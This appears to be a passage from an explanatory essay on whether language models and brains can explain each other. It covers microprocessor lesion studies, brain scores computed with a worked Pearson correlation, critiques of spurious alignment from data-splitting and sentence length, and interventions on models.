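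Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscientists would not understand the brain just by collecting more data and analysing it with these methods.

Brains differ from microprocessors in ways that could weaken the comparison. A typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, and brains can often compensate for damage. Jonas and Kording accept this, but point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, because it is small, has only one kind of component, and does exactly the same thing every time.

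"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" also acknowledges that starting a game involves many operations at once. If the chip had only repeated a single sum, removing transistors might have revealed the adder. Neuroscientists have the same problem, because even a simple laboratory task uses attention, memory and several senses.

A further weakness is that *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders* differ in their programs, which the chip reads from memory, rather than in the chip itself. Removing transistors therefore could not have revealed the difference. A brain or a trained transformer stores what it has learned in its own connections, so damaging them should reveal more.

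The study is therefore a good warning against collecting data and hoping an explanation will emerge, but it is weaker evidence that nobody can find one. Jonas and Kording say that the right hypothesis about a system would be fairly easy to test if someone could think of it, but that the number of possible hypotheses about the brain is enormous.

They recommend that neuroscientists first test their methods on systems whose workings are known. Researchers who study transformers can do this too, by building a transformer whose procedure they know. *Making sense of transformer success* mentions RASP, a programming language for simple tasks. Other software can convert a RASP program into an equivalent transformer. If a method can't recover the program from that transformer, we have little reason to trust what it finds in a chatbot.

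### Using a model and a brain to study each other

Some researchers compare models with brains directly. Angius, Perconti and colleagues (2024), in *Co-Simulations of Brain Language Processing using Neural Language Models*, contrast this work with ordinary simulation, which they illustrate with a robot lobster. In 2000 Grasso and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a lobster finds food by a simple rule, in which a stronger smell at one antenna drives the legs on the opposite side harder and so turns the animal towards the smell. They built a wheeled robot that followed this rule and put it in a tank with a trail of chemicals. The robot found the source from 60 centimetres away but not from 100. They rejected the hypothesis, which they could do because they knew exactly which rule the robot followed.

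Nobody knows which rules GPT-2 follows, so in co-simulation researchers first draw a hypothesis about the model from what they know about the brain. For example, some areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, process sounds, while others combine information over longer stretches of speech. GPT-2's early and late layers may differ in a similar way. Researchers test this by checking which layers best match which areas, and then use the model to predict brain activity.

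They measure the match with a "brain score". People listen to a story in a scanner that uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the oxygen in the blood as a sign of brain activity. The model processes the same story. For each small region of the brain, researchers look for the weighted sum of the model's internal numbers that best predicts the region's activity. They then try this sum on parts of the story that they did not use to find it. If $y_s$ is the region's actual response to item $s$ and $\hat{y}_s$ is the prediction, the score is the Pearson correlation between them:

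$$r = \frac{\sum_s (y_s - \bar{y})(\hat{y}_s - \bar{\hat{y}})}{\sqrt{\sum_s (y_s - \bar{y})^2 \, \sum_s (\hat{y}_s - \bar{\hat{y}})^2}}$$

The bars mark averages. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the responses, and 0 means there is no such relationship.

Suppose a region's responses to four sentences are 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the model predicts 2, 2, 3 and 5. Both lists average 3.

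| Sentence | Response minus average | Prediction minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The products add up to 7. The squares in the second column add up to 10 and those in the third to 6, so $r = 7/\sqrt{60}$, or about 0.90. Real scores are usually much lower, because fMRI recordings are noisy.

In 2022 Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King compared various language models with brain recordings from about 100 people reading 400 separate Dutch sentences. (*Making sense of transformer success* gives 204 people, but that is the whole dataset, including those who listened instead.) How closely a model matched the recordings depended mainly on how well it could predict words from context.

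Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, used brain recordings from 304 people listening to short stories. They confirmed that GPT-2's activity predicted the listeners' brain activity. Adding information about words the listeners had not yet heard improved the predictions by 23 per cent on average, with the largest gain for words about eight ahead. Areas at the front of the brain seemed to predict further ahead than areas at the side. They suggest that the brain constantly makes predictions over several timescales, whereas GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next token.

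A brain area that only keeps track of the topic might produce some of the same gain, because a story about a shipwreck is likely to mention the sea now and something similar eight words later. It is less clear why topic tracking would make the gain largest at eight words.

Larger models also fit brain recordings better. In 2023 Richard Antonello and colleagues tested models with between 125 million and 30 billion weights on recordings from three people. The fit rose with the logarithm of a model's size, so each doubling added about the same amount, roughly 2 per cent. The total improvement was about 15 per cent over nearly eight doublings.

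*Making sense of transformer success* interprets this as a growing similarity in structure. But Antonello and colleagues measured how well the models predicted brain activity. A larger model represents more facts about a text, so it is more likely to include the facts that a brain region responds to, whether or not the model and the brain have a similar structure.

The paper also cites the "perfect symmetry" of the brain score as a reason for speaking of co-simulation. The correlation formula is symmetrical, since swapping $y$ and $\hat{y}$ gives the same result. But the whole procedure isn't, because researchers first have to find the weighted sum that turns the model's activity into a prediction of brain activity. GPT-2 might contain everything needed to predict a brain region, along with a great deal that the region lacks. The region would then predict GPT-2's activity poorly. To learn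 about the model from the brain, researchers would have to predict the model's activity from brain activity and score those predictions separately.

### How much of the match is trivial

A model can get a good brain score for uninteresting reasons. Suppose the four sentences in the example have 4, 6, 8 and 10 words. Their lengths then correlate at 0.99 with the region's responses, so counting words would score higher than the language model.

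Something similar happened in a 2021 study by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues, one of the most influential on brain scores. They compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. In one set, GPT2-XL predicted all the variation that was not noise. They took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT-2, may be optimised to predict the next word. Even untrained models did well, which they thought might mean that the transformer architecture itself resembles the brain.

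*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same recordings, focusing on two experiments in which people read short passages, one with nine participants and the other with six. Schrimpf and colleagues had randomly split the sentences into one group for fitting the predictions and another for testing them, so sentences from the same passage often ended up in both. Scans taken close together in time tend to look alike whatever the person is reading. A model could therefore score well just by identifying which sentences came from the same passage.

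To measure this effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that had no information about language, only about which scans were close together in the same passage. With the random division, it beat GPT2-XL in both experiments, and it accounted for 81.5 per cent of what GPT2-XL had explained in one and 62.7 per cent in the other.

When the team kept each passage in one group, the pattern across GPT2-XL's layers reversed, and the middle layers went from worst to best at predicting brain activity. This is a serious problem for co-simulation, because a hypothesis about the order of a model's layers could pass or fail depending on how researchers divided the sentences.

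Feghhi and colleagues also explained why untrained models can predict brain activity. A sentence's length and its position in the passage predicted brain activity at least as well on their own as they did with the untrained GPT2-XL added. The model's known design explains how it can encode length and position even with random weights. Each position in the text has its own vector, so sentences in the same place get similar numbers. GELU suppresses negative numbers, which makes its outputs positive on average, so when researchers add up the vectors for all the tokens in a sentence, longer sentences get larger totals.

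The trained model did somewhat better, but length, position and a fixed vector for each word accounted for most of its score. Information about the intended sense of each word and about sentence structure added only a little. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026), by the same team, extended the analysis and found that position and word rate (how quickly words arrive) performed about as well as trained language models on the three sets of recordings.

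The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed an earlier version of that work in *Open reviews* (2025). He agrees that the random division was a mistake, but worries that people will use it to dismiss the whole field. He checked several other studies, including those by Caucheteux and colleagues, and found that they had kept neighbouring scans together. Many fMRI studies since 2016 have also taken word rate into account.

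Nastase adds that the three sets of recordings are small and unusual. Two of them involve only five people each, and some participants read isolated sentences instead of stories. The link between a model's accuracy at predicting words and its fit to the brain disappeared in these recordings, but Caucheteux and King had found it in a much larger sample. Nastase would want to see the critics' result in larger and more natural datasets before accepting it as general. That is fair, and the published article says that many studies avoid the problems it describes.

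Newer work also defends the match. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the match holds under other measures of similarity and is specific to models trained on human language. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) may help to reconcile this with the critics' findings. It reports that transformers predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French, but that the differences between layers did not follow the pattern expected if prediction or compression of information caused the match. Models and brains may match mainly because both respond to the meanings of words, which would be a real but unsurprising similarity between two systems that process the same story.

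### What a correlation leaves out

A model and a brain could respond to the same features of a story by quite different means, and even a perfect brain score would not reveal the difference. Mercury and digital thermometers give almost identical readings because both respond to temperature, but the first works because a liquid expands and the second because heat changes an electrical resistance.

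*Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* shows that the model that fits a set of judgements best is not always the one that produced them. The researchers took 20 vision models that they had fitted to 4.5 million human judgements about which of several objects was the odd one out. They used one model at a time to generate artificial judgements, so they knew which model should match, and then fitted all 20 models to these judgements. Flexible fitting sometimes made the wrong model fit best, much as flexible translations caused misleading matches when researchers tried to match algorithms to networks.

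Stricter comparisons can separate models that look equally good. Höfling et al. (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared vision models by how their match to one brain region relates to their match to others. Models with nearly the same score for one region differed sharply. They conclude that an ordinary score may be enough to choose a useful tool for predicting brain activity, but that claiming a model and the brain share an algorithm requires stronger evidence.

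One poorly understood system can still help to explain another. In 1987 Melanie Lee and Paul Nurse found that a human gene could do the job of a defective yeast gene that controls cell division. Nobody fully understood cell division in either organism, but the fact that yeast could divide using the human gene was excellent evidence that the two organisms share part of the mechanism.

In a 2024 study, Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a GPT model to find new sentences predicted to strongly raise or lower activity in the brain's language areas. The sentences had the predicted effects on people whose brain data the team had not used to fit the model. The team then compared the sentences and found that the response depended largely on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was, which people can understand without understanding GPT.

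Researchers can also intervene on the model. Some have trained language models to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting text well. These models did substantially worse than comparable ones on more than 200 language tests. This suggests that the match to the brain is related to language ability, although the training may have damaged other useful information as well. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026) recommends more work of this kind, in which neuroscientists alter AI models as biologists alter flies or mice. *Making sense of transformer success* (2025) said that nobody had yet used interventions to compare models with brains, but suggested them as an alternative to co-simulation.

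A model can also teach us about people without working as they do. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) distinguishes explanations of how something could happen from explanations of how it actually happens. Some linguists argue that nobody could learn a complex grammar from examples without innate knowledge of language. A transformer that learns one without built-in grammatical rules is evidence against this claim, even if children learn in a completely different way. The evidence is weaker if the model needs thousands of times as much text as a child hears, but *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reviews studies in which models learned a good deal of sentence structure from more realistic amounts of text.

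Suzuki and Sugawara argue that a model would have to take in the same kind of input as people and broadly predict their behaviour to explain how they actually use language. Its internal parts would also have to correspond to mechanisms in the brain, at a suitable level of detail. They think current language models don't meet these requirements.

Co-simulation is even less promising as a way to explain the model. Researchers can already read and change every number in GPT-2, so they have little reason to study its layers mainly through slow, noisy measurements of blood in a person's brain. The brain is more useful as a source of ideas. A theory about human consciousness led Anthropic's researchers to look for a shared workspace in Claude, but their evidence that it exists came from swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model, which didn't require a brain scan.
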